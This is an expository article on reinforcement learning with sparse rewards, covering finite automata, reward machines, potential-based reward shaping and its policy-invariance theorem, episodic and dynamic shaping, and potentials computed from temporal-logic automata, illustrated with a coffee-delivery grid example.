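# Intrinsic rewards derived from the alphabet of a finite automaton in reinforcement learning

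## Sparse rewards, finite automata and their alphabets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or the controller of a robot) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after every action, and it defines the task. A designer who wants a robot to deliver coffee might set the reward to 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. This reward is easy to specify but hard to learn from, because every action receives 0 until the robot happens to deliver its first cup.

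Many such tasks consist of a few events that have to happen in a certain order, and a finite automaton can describe them. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states, which moves from state to state as it reads a sequence of symbols. The set of symbols it can read is its alphabet. In the coffee task, the symbols stand for events such as arriving at the coffee machine. Because the alphabet already lists the events that matter for the task, a learning method can give the agent extra rewards when they occur, so that it has something to learn from before its first delivery.

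### Decision processes and Q-learning

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s, a, s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. On a grid, the state might be the agent's square and the actions might be moves in the four directions. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent's square does not meet this requirement if the task also depends on whether the agent has already picked up coffee.

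A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives, for each state, a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing each action.

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, but as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent weighs distant rewards almost as heavily as near ones.

The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow a given step $t$:

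$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

An optimal policy maximizes the expected return from every state. Suppose the only reward is a 1 that arrives with the fourth action, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The return from the start is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. A route with two wasted steps returns $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the shorter route is better. Without discounting, both routes return exactly 1 and are equally good.

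Q-learning is a method for finding an optimal policy without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the return it would get by taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the entry a little towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

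Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Most agents keep exploring by following an $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, acting at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise taking the action with the highest entry.

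### Why a late reward is hard to find

The "infinitely often" condition can be impractical when rewards are sparse. The standard example is the combination lock, an MDP in which only one sequence of actions leads to a reward and any wrong action makes the attempt fail. Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses it to show that $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration can need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband et al., 2017) gives a similar example, in which an agent acting at random needs $2^N$ attempts on average to reach a chest $N$ steps away. For $N = 50$, that is more than a quadrillion attempts (about $10^{15}$).

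The agent also doesn't improve before its first reward. Jin and colleagues point out in an appendix to *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) that if the table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the agent first hits the whole rewarded sequence. Each update combines the reward with the best entry for the next state, and until then both are zero.

The same thing happens when the steps are events rather than single actions. Suppose an agent wandering at random has a one in ten chance of producing each required event, once it is next in the sequence, before the attempt runs out. The agent then completes a one-event task in one attempt out of 10, a two-event task in one out of 100, a four-event task in one out of 10,000 and a six-event task in one out of a million. If $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is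 $1-(1-p)^K$. In a thousand attempts, the agent almost certainly finds the reward if the task has two events. The chance is about 63 percent with three events, about 10 percent with four and about 0.1 percent with six.

If the agent receives a reward for each event, it needs about ten attempts to reach the first one by chance. If it then learns to repeat that event reliably, it needs about ten more to reach the second, and so on. Six events take around sixty attempts plus the time spent learning, instead of a million. These figures are crude, since real events are neither independent nor equally hard, and reliable repetition takes practice. But intermediate rewards are appealing almost entirely because the attempts needed for each event add up instead of multiplying.

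The usual real example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first 100 points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a rope, climb down a second ladder and jump over a skull to reach a key. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2019) note in *DeepSynth* that DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, failed to score at all. In games like this, the agent can also settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing (*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

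Sparse rewards remain a problem for larger models. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training a video-generating model to solve puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised its success rate from 66.1 to 72.9 percent. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the equivalent failure in language models. GRPO, a common training method, learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so it gets no training signal when all of them fail.

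A reward is called sparse when it is zero at almost every step. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) argue that sparsity alone does not explain why such tasks are hard to learn. They define reward density as the share of an MDP's possible transitions that give more than the base reward, and call the reward sparse when that share is far below 1. They took a small environment with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarded, and removed up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the density, but an agent exploring at random reached the exit less often. They attribute the difficulty to steps that the agent must take to reach the goal but that earn no reward.

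Their second experiment is more relevant here. In a grid game, a team of agents has to get past lasers to reach the exit, and crossing a laser gives no reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser in an attempt, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The agents learned a good policy much faster. When the added reward was delayed by one to four steps, the results got worse as the delay grew, although the amount of reward stayed the same. This is one small game, and the experimenters knew in advance which events to reward. Still, it suggests that a good source of intermediate rewards would reward the necessary events at the step on which they happen. Molinghen and Lenaerts also tried HAVEN and MASER, two existing methods that look for subgoals on their own, and neither beat a plain baseline.

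### Propositions, symbols and automata

An automaton can supply both if someone first translates the raw environment into events. The translation starts from propositions, which are named facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A labelling function detects which propositions hold. On a grid, it can look up the agent's square. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hasanbeig and colleagues used pixel overlap, so the proposition "rope" is true if the player's figure touches the rope on the screen.

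The set of all propositions true at one step forms a single symbol, also known as a label. If no proposition is true, the symbol is the empty set. The alphabet is the set of all possible symbols, so $n$ propositions give an alphabet of $2^n$ symbols. Usage varies, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses "alphabet" to mean the propositions themselves. The labelling function produces one symbol per step, and the sequence of symbols from an attempt, or episode, is its trace.

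A deterministic finite automaton has five parts:

- a finite set of states $U$;
- a starting state $u_0$;
- an alphabet $\Sigma$;
- a transition function $\delta$, which gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol;
- a set of accepting states.

The automaton starts in $u_0$ and reads the trace from left to right, changing state according to $\delta$. It accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. When the automaton represents a task, acceptance means that the agent has done what the designer asked.

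An automaton's only memory is its finite set of states, so it cannot describe some tasks. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives unbounded counting as the typical case. For example, an automaton cannot express "visit the office exactly as often as the coffee machine" if the number of visits has no limit. It can still express tasks that involve ordering, choices, loops and prohibitions.

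### Fetch coffee, then go to the office

Most of this literature shares an example that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced, an office on a grid. In Parac and colleagues' version, the grid is 12 squares by 9 and the agent moves up, down, left or right. The eight propositions are coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked places A, B, C and D. They can combine into 256 symbols, but at most one proposition is true on any square, so only nine symbols occur, one for each proposition and the empty one.

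The agent gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then going to the office. The task depends on only two propositions, *coffee* (the agent is at the coffee machine) and *office* (the agent is at the office). The alphabet therefore has four symbols: {}, {coffee}, {office} and {coffee, office}, the last of which never occurs on this grid.

The automaton needs three states. In $u_0$ the agent has no coffee. The automaton stays there on {} and on {office}, because visiting the office empty-handed achieves nothing, and it moves to $u_1$ on {coffee}. In $u_1$ the agent has coffee. The automaton stays there on {} and on {coffee}, and it moves to $u_A$ on {office}. $u_A$ is accepting, and the episode ends there. (Toro Icarte and colleagues also fail the agent for stepping on a decoration, which takes one more state.) The move from $u_1$ to $u_A$ earns the reward of 1, and every other move earns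 0. An automaton like this one, with rewards on its transitions, is a reward machine.

Parac and colleagues follow an agent that starts at square (4, 6), next to the coffee machine at (3, 6), with the office at (4, 4):

| Action | Square reached | Symbol | Automaton state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | {} | $u_0$ | none |
| left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | $u_1$ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | {} | $u_1$ | 0 |
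| down | (4, 5) | {} | $u_1$ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | {office} | $u_A$ | 1 |

The trace is {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, and the automaton accepts it. The proposition *coffee* is true for only one step. After that, the state $u_1$ records the visit.

Suppose instead that the agent skips the coffee and goes down twice. Its trace is {}, {}, {office}, the automaton stays in $u_0$, and the reward is 0. Both episodes end with the same move, down from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but the reward for that move is 1 in the earlier episode and 0 in this one. No reward function that depends only on squares and actions can give the correct reward in both. The reward is therefore non-Markovian with respect to the grid position, meaning that it depends on the history.

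This problem is practical as well as formal. The successful agent visits (4, 6) twice. It should go left the first time, to get the coffee, and down the second time, towards the office. A Q-table indexed by squares has only one row for (4, 6), so it cannot store a different best action for each visit.

The remedy is to combine the environment state and the automaton state into a product state $(s, u)$. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with its usual probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the labelling function maps the new situation to a symbol, and the automaton moves to $u' = \delta(u, \text{symbol})$. The two moves with conflicting rewards now start from different product states, $((4,5), u_1)$ and $((4,5), u_0)$, so they can have rewards of 1 and 0 without contradiction. The square (4, 6) also has one row for an agent without coffee and another for an agent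 with it. The reward is now Markovian, so ordinary Q-learning applies, with its convergence guarantee. Toro Icarte and colleagues add that a policy over product states earns the same expected return in the enlarged MDP as in the original task, so the enlargement does not change the task.

The drawback is a bigger table, with 324 product states (108 squares times 3 automaton states). The agent does not have to build this product in advance, because it only needs to track the automaton's current state as it goes.

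The product does not make the reward any easier to find. The agent still receives no reward at the coffee machine, and four random moves from (4, 6) reproduce the route in the table with probability 1/256, with or without the automaton. After the first success, basic Q-learning raises only the Q-value of the final move, and later passes carry the value back towards the start one step at a time. However, the automaton moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ as soon as the agent reaches the coffee machine, and a method can use this transition as a signal to reward progress.

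### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Such a reward would be intrinsic, meaning that the learning method adds it to guide the agent. The extrinsic reward defines the task, here the 1 for a delivery. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two by origin, with extrinsic reward coming from the environment and intrinsic reward from the learner. When a language model trains on mathematics problems, the reward for a correct answer is extrinsic and is the only one needed to define the best policy, while a reward for putting the answer in the expected format is intrinsic.

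The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means an animal's drive to do something for its own sake. Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated playroom in which a toy monkey cries out only after a sequence of 14 actions involving a light switch, music, a ball and a bell. Their agent received intrinsic rewards for changes in light and sound. Each reward was proportional to the agent's error in predicting the event, so it shrank as the predictions improved. The agent learned to work the light first, then built on that skill until it could make the monkey cry out. The designers had to decide which events counted as interesting, and they chose ones meant to suit many environments. An automaton's alphabet can supply interesting events that are specific to the task.

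The agent learns from a combination of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives a weighted average as one common way to combine them, $r = \lambda r_{\text{int}} + (1-\lambda) r_{\text{ext}}$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, while Hasanbeig and colleagues add a multiple of the intrinsic reward to the full extrinsic one. In both cases, Q-learning maximises the discounted sum of the combined reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) concludes that no hard computational feature separates the two kinds of reward. They differ in how they are used, since people judge the finished agent by the extrinsic reward alone.

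An agent can earn a high combined reward and still do badly at the task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them at the cost of the game. In the coffee task, an intrinsic reward of 0.2 for every arrival at the coffee machine can cause the same problem, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no time limit. An agent that fetches the coffee and delivers it gets $0.2 + 0.729 = 0.929$. An agent that steps on and off the machine's square forever collects 0.2 on every second step, for a discounted total of $0.2 / (1 - 0.81) \approx 1.05$, so the best policy is never to deliver the coffee. At 0.1 per arrival, the loop yields only about 0.53, compared with 0.83 for delivery, so delivering is better again, but a designer facing a new task has no obvious way to know where the threshold lies. Rules that give the reward only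 once per episode, or that reward progress and penalize losing it (potential-based shaping), are meant to avoid this guesswork.

Two questions apply to any method in this family. How does it turn the symbols of an alphabet, or the automaton's transitions on reading them, into rewards? Under what conditions does an agent that maximises those rewards still do the original task?

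## When an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, 1996 to 2017

Researchers in automated planning worked on history-dependent rewards before reinforcement learning researchers did. A planner computes a policy from known transition probabilities instead of learning it by trial and error, but non-Markovian rewards, like the one for coffee delivery, cause the same problem in both settings. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove proposed attaching rewards to temporal logic formulas, which describe the whole history up to the present step.

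The same three researchers restate the method in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997). Their logic, PLTL (Past Linear Temporal Logic), adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "Previously $f$" means that $f$ was true one step ago. "Once $f$" means that $f$ has been true at some point, including now, and "always $f$" means that it has been true at every point. "$f$ since $g$" means that $g$ was true at some point and $f$ has been true ever since. The agent receives the reward at every step where the formula holds, so in the coffee task it receives a reward of 1 whenever "office and once coffee" is true.

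Thiébaux and colleagues (2006), in *Representing Rewards with PLTL*, go through the behaviours that Bacchus and colleagues thought worth rewarding. Among them are:

| What earns the reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| $f$, every time it happens | $f$ |
| $f$, the first time only | $f$ and not previously once $f$ |
| $f_1$, then $f_2$, then $f_3$ on consecutive steps | previously previously $f_1$, and previously $f_2$, and $f_3$ |
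| $f$, the first time after each command $c$ | $f$ and previously (not $f$ since $c$) |

The formula for a first occurrence is the rule that later researchers used as a first-visit bonus. The logic is slightly less expressive than finite automata. It cannot express "an even number of steps", as Thiébaux and colleagues note, but a two-state automaton can.

To solve such a task, the planner converts it into an ordinary MDP with a larger state. The 1997 version adds true-or-false variables that summarize the history. The coffee task needs one, "once coffee", which is true if coffee is true now or if the variable was true a step ago, so the planner can update it without looking further back. This variable separates the automaton states $u_0$ and $u_1$, so the result is the product construction in a different notation. The 1996 version lists every expanded state explicitly, which takes time exponential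 in the number of variables in the problem but can produce the smallest possible MDP. It also keeps enough history to determine every future reward, so each policy earns the same total in the new MDP as in the original task.

The conversion adds memory but leaves the rewards as sparse as they were.

### Bonuses for progress

In the 1990s, robotics researchers dealt with sparse rewards by rewarding partial progress, which they called reward shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that Gullapalli and Barto used shaping in 1992 to train a robot to press keys, and that Mataric gave intermediate rewards to a group of foraging robots in 1994.

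The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the roughly half of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest, so circling was a good policy under this reward function.

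Other designers had the same problem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells the case of a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

In a lecture on the paper that solved this problem, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle to a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100, and there is no discounting. Moving one position to the right and back gives a total of −2. With a bonus of 3 for each move to the right, a move right gives 2 and a move left still gives −1, so the same round trip gives a total of 1. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more reward than any agent that finishes.

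The obvious fix is to subtract 3 from the reward for each move to the left. The round trip then gives a total reward of −2, as in the original task.

### The policy invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general rule in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to each reward the change in potential:

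$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let $M$ be the original MDP with reward $R$, and let $M'$ be the same MDP with reward $R + F$. The theorem states that $M$ and $M'$ have the same optimal policies. The potential can be any function of the state, including a useless or misleading one. If $\gamma = 1$, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward.

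The shortest proof adds up the extra rewards along a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ that the agent might pass through. For the first three steps, with each reward discounted as usual, they come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The two terms in $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ cancel as well. What remains is $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. A sum in which neighbouring terms cancel like this is a telescoping sum, and after $N$ steps it has the same shape:

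$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\gamma < 1$, the potential is bounded and the process goes on forever, then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. The extra rewards therefore add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ on every possible sequence, whatever the agent does. Averaging over the sequences that a policy $\pi$ produces gives

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

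where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return in $M$ from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $Q'^\pi$ is the same quantity in $M'$. The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action. All the actions available in a state move down together, the best one remains the best, and the optimal policies are the same.

Klassen gives a different proof. He subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal Q-values and rearranges the result into the corresponding equation for $M'$. He also points out that the identity holds for every policy. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the optimum in $M'$ therefore falls exactly 0.01 short in $M$, so near-optimal policies in $M'$ are also near-optimal in $M$.

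In the coffee task, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no time limit, a flat bonus of 0.2 for each arrival at the coffee machine made it better to step on and off the machine's square forever than to deliver the coffee. If a potential of $2/9$ on that square and 0 everywhere else replaces the bonus, an arrival still adds $0.9 \times 2/9 = 0.2$, but leaving subtracts $2/9 \approx 0.222$. The departure comes one step later, so discounting reduces the loss to 0.2, which cancels the gain.

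| Behaviour | No added reward | Flat bonus of 0.2 | Potential of 2/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee and deliver it | 0.729 | 0.929 | 0.729 |
| Step on and off forever | 0 | 1.05 | 0 |

This potential is safe but not very helpful, since it penalises the agent for setting off towards the office. It makes more sense to assign $2/9$ to every state in which the agent has coffee, wherever it is on the grid. The agent then earns 0.2 on picking up the coffee, loses about 0.022 on each step that it keeps the coffee, and loses the full $2/9$ on delivery, when it also gets its reward of 1. The totals are again 0.729 for delivering and 0 for wandering about with the coffee forever. The automaton state records whether the agent has coffee, and researchers later computed potentials of this kind directly from an automaton.

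### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, $V^*(s)$, which is the expected return from $s$ under an optimal policy. Every state in $M'$ then has an optimal value of zero. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the best action has an expected immediate reward of 0 and every worse action has less. In the coffee task, the starting square is worth 0.729 and the coffee machine's square, with coffee in hand, is worth 0.81. A step to the machine earns $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.729 = 0$. A step in the opposite direction leads to a square worth about 0.656 and earns about $-0.14$.

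A designer who knew $V^*$ would have no need to train an agent, but a potential based on a rough estimate of it can give much of the same benefit. Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random one otherwise. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so they set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential.

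Their other experiment is close to an automaton task. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, which makes five subgoals, and the state included a record of the flags collected so far. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals achieved and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If $t$ is 40, the potential starts at $-36$ and rises to $-28$, $-20$, $-12$ and $-4$ as the agent picks up the flags. There was no discounting, so each flag earned 8, and a step that collected nothing earned no added reward. The agent could not collect this reward twice, because the record of flags never went backwards. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can shorten learning substantially.

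### In what sense a potential is necessary

The abstract of the 1999 paper also calls the potential form necessary, in the sense that any other added reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". A bonus of another form may still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks.

The necessity result applies to a designer who knows the states, the actions and the discount factor but not the transition probabilities or the original rewards. If $F$ does not have the potential form, then some choice of probabilities and rewards exists for which the added reward makes a bad policy look best. A short argument for tasks that end shows why. Suppose first that, from each state, all routes to the end earn the same discounted total of added reward. Define $\Phi(s)$ as minus that total. The total from $s$ equals the added reward for the first step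 plus $\gamma$ times the total from the next state, so

$$-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$$

which rearranges to the potential form. An $F$ without the potential form must therefore have two routes from the same state with different totals, say 0.3 and 0.1. Now imagine a task in which the agent can choose either route and the original reward makes the 0.1 route better by 0.1. The agent trained with $F$ takes the other one.

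But the designer's actual task may contain no such pair of routes, or its original rewards may be large enough to outweigh the difference. For example, the flat coffee bonus is not potential-based at either 0.1 or 0.2 per arrival, but at 0.1 delivering the coffee remains the best policy. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) shows that an added reward is also harmless if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. To arrange this, the designer has to know the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually starts without. He also notes that the existing necessity proofs relied on MDPs built specially to produce the failure.

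Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later characterized all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. There are more of these than there are transformations that preserve optimal policies in every task. A bonus that lacks the potential form therefore has no general guarantee, and someone has to check it against each task.

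### Episodes that end

The proof covers infinite sequences of states. Most experiments stop an episode when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time, so the sum has finitely many terms. The extra rewards then add up to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, where $s_N$ is the state in which the episode stops. The agent cannot control $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions affect where and when the episode stops, so $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can change which policy is best.

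Grześ demonstrates this with two goals, each one step away from a state of potential 0. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Their shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first goal whenever $\gamma$ is greater than $10/99$, or about 0.1, and practically every experiment uses a larger discount factor.

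His solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode stops. This includes an ordinary state where the time limit interrupts the agent, though that state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent passes through it. Suppose that having coffee has a potential of 5 and that episodes last at most 10 steps. If the final potential stays at 5, an agent that picks up the coffee on the first step and then stands still until time runs out gets $0.9^{10} \times 5 \approx 1.74$, while a prompt delivery gets only 0.729. If the final potential is zero, the added reward on the last step cancels everything the idle agent gained earlier, and its total is 0.

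Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last added *reward* to zero. That doesn't work because the sum then stops one step sooner and leaves the term $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})$, so the agent can increase its return through the potential of the state just before the end.

The one exception is that when $\gamma = 1$, all end states can share any constant potential, because every episode gains the same amount. In Klassen's bicycle example, the goal has a potential of 9, which adds 9 to every completed ride, so their ranking stays the same. With discounting, the same constant would add more to the return of a short episode than a long one and could change the best policy.

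### Potentials that change during learning

Ng and colleagues assumed a fixed potential. A method that builds its potential automatically will often revise it as the agent gathers experience, and some researchers believed that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The potential can keep changing forever if the added reward is

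$$F = \gamma\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

where $t$ is the time at which the agent arrived in $s$ and $t'$ the time at which it arrived in $s'$. The telescoping works as before, since the amount that each step adds is the amount that the following step subtracts.

An implementation can easily get this wrong by looking up $\Phi(s)$ again when the agent leaves the state. Suppose a state has a potential of 0.2 when the agent enters it, and the learning method raises this to 0.5 before the agent leaves. The next step should subtract 0.2. If it subtracts 0.5, the agent loses 0.3 in reward for a reason unrelated to the task. If the potential had fallen instead, the agent would have gained reward it hadn't earned.

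Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with deliberately bad potentials. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of $-1$ per step and 100 at the goal. One version of the agent received a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a state. Another drew its random potentials from a range that grew with distance from the goal, which tended to send it the wrong way. The added rewards were often many times larger than the penalty for a step, but in 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, both versions learned the 41-step route on average. So did an agent with no shaping, which learned it faster than either.

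### Learning speed

The maze result shows how narrow the theorem is. The theorem covers only which policies are optimal, not how long an agent will take to find one or how it will behave if training stops halfway. Klassen's observation about near-optimal policies does apply to a half-trained agent, in that its shortfall is the same in $M$ and $M'$, but that shortfall can be any size. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch the coffee but has not yet found the office would have a real return of zero.

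An equivalence due to Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), helps to explain what shaping does to learning. Take two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards from a fixed potential and starts with a table of zeros. The other gets no shaping, but its table starts with $Q(s,a) = \Phi(s)$. If both have the same experiences, the second agent's entries always exceed the first agent's by exactly $\Phi(s)$. To see why, write the second table as $Q + \Phi$ and look at the error that each agent corrects after a step. For the agent without shaping it is

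$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

Taking $\Phi(s')$ out of the maximum gives

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

which is the error of the shaped agent. The two tables change by the same amount, and the gap between them stays the same. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent only compares the entries within a row, so both agents also choose their actions with the same probabilities.

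A fixed potential is equivalent to a set of initial guesses about how good each state is. Good guesses greatly reduce the exploration an agent needs and bad ones slow its learning, but experience gradually overwrites both. Adding a constant to the potential raises or lowers every initial estimate, which can affect learning but doesn't change the best policy. An agent that starts with high estimates tends to try more actions before it settles.

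The equivalence fails for potentials that change over time. Devlin and Kudenko show that an initial table cannot reproduce them, because it contains only the values known at the start.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table, and the training software often rescales rewards or reuses old experience. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) examines which guarantees survive these changes and considers it unresolved how quickly a shaping reward can adapt without destabilizing the learner. Even clipping rewards can break the cancellation. If the software clips every reward to the range from $-1$ to 1, an agent that gains 5 in one step and then loses 1 in each of five later steps is credited with a gain of only 1 but a loss of 5.

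### What to check

Someone who wants the theorem's guarantee for a particular added reward has to check four things.

- **The potential depends on the state that the policy sees.** Suppose the potential depends on having coffee but the Q-table has one row per square. The added reward is then non-Markovian for this agent, so the policy has to see the automaton state too. Potentials that also depend on the action need an extra correction. According to Forbes and colleagues, the agent must add the potential back to its Q-values, because the amount subtracted is no longer the same for every action.
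- **The shaping reward uses the learner's own discount factor.** Suppose the learner has $\gamma = 0.9$ but the designer leaves $\gamma$ out of the shaping formula and gives the coffee machine's square a potential of 2. The agent gains 2 on arrival and loses 2 on leaving, which discounting reduces to 1.8. Each visit makes a profit of 0.2, and stepping on and off forever is worth 1.05 again, against 0.929 for delivering the coffee.
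- **The potential is zero wherever the episode stops**, including at a time limit.
- **Each step subtracts the value that the previous step added**, even if the potential has changed in between. A bonus that the agent never has to pay back, such as a single payment for the first visit to the coffee machine, fails this test as it stands. Forbes and colleagues have since developed ways to convert such bonuses into potential form.

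## Computing rewards from a known automaton, 2017 to 2022

A designer who has a task's automaton can compute a potential from it instead of inventing one by hand. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers worked out how to translate a written specification into an automaton and compute intermediate rewards from it.

### From a formula to a potential

In *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (2017), Camacho, Chen and colleagues started from formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf). These formulas describe what happens from the current step onward, whereas those used by Bacchus and colleagues describe the past. "Next $f$" means that $f$ will be true one step from now. "Eventually $f$" means that $f$ is true now or at some later step, and "always $f$" means that $f$ is true from now until the trace ends. "$f$ until $g$" means that $g$ becomes true at some point and $f$ is true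 up to then. The coffee task is written "eventually (coffee and eventually office)".

Standard software translates such a formula into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. Each automaton state can be read as the part of the task that remains. In $u_0$, the whole formula remains. In $u_1$, the agent has coffee and only "eventually office" remains. In $u_A$, the agent has then reached the office and nothing remains. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

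Camacho and colleagues counted the transitions from each automaton state to the nearest accepting state and made the potential fall linearly with that number. In an extended version of the paper, Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot that earns 100 only if its patient takes medication after lunch. The automaton has one state for before lunch, one for after lunch and one for success, with potentials of 0, 50 and 100. States from which the task can no longer be completed can have a potential of zero. The method also subtracts any remaining potential on the last step of the episode, a correction that Grześ showed to be necessary.

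They tested these potentials on planners, which know the transition probabilities. PROST, one of the best at the time, chooses an action by simulating what might follow, but it looks only a limited number of steps ahead and often finds no reward within them. In one test problem, a student had to pass every course in a degree without taking any course before its prerequisites, and the only reward came at the end. When the degree had four years of four courses each, all five planner configurations failed in all 30 runs without a potential and succeeded in all 30 with one that rose with each course passed.

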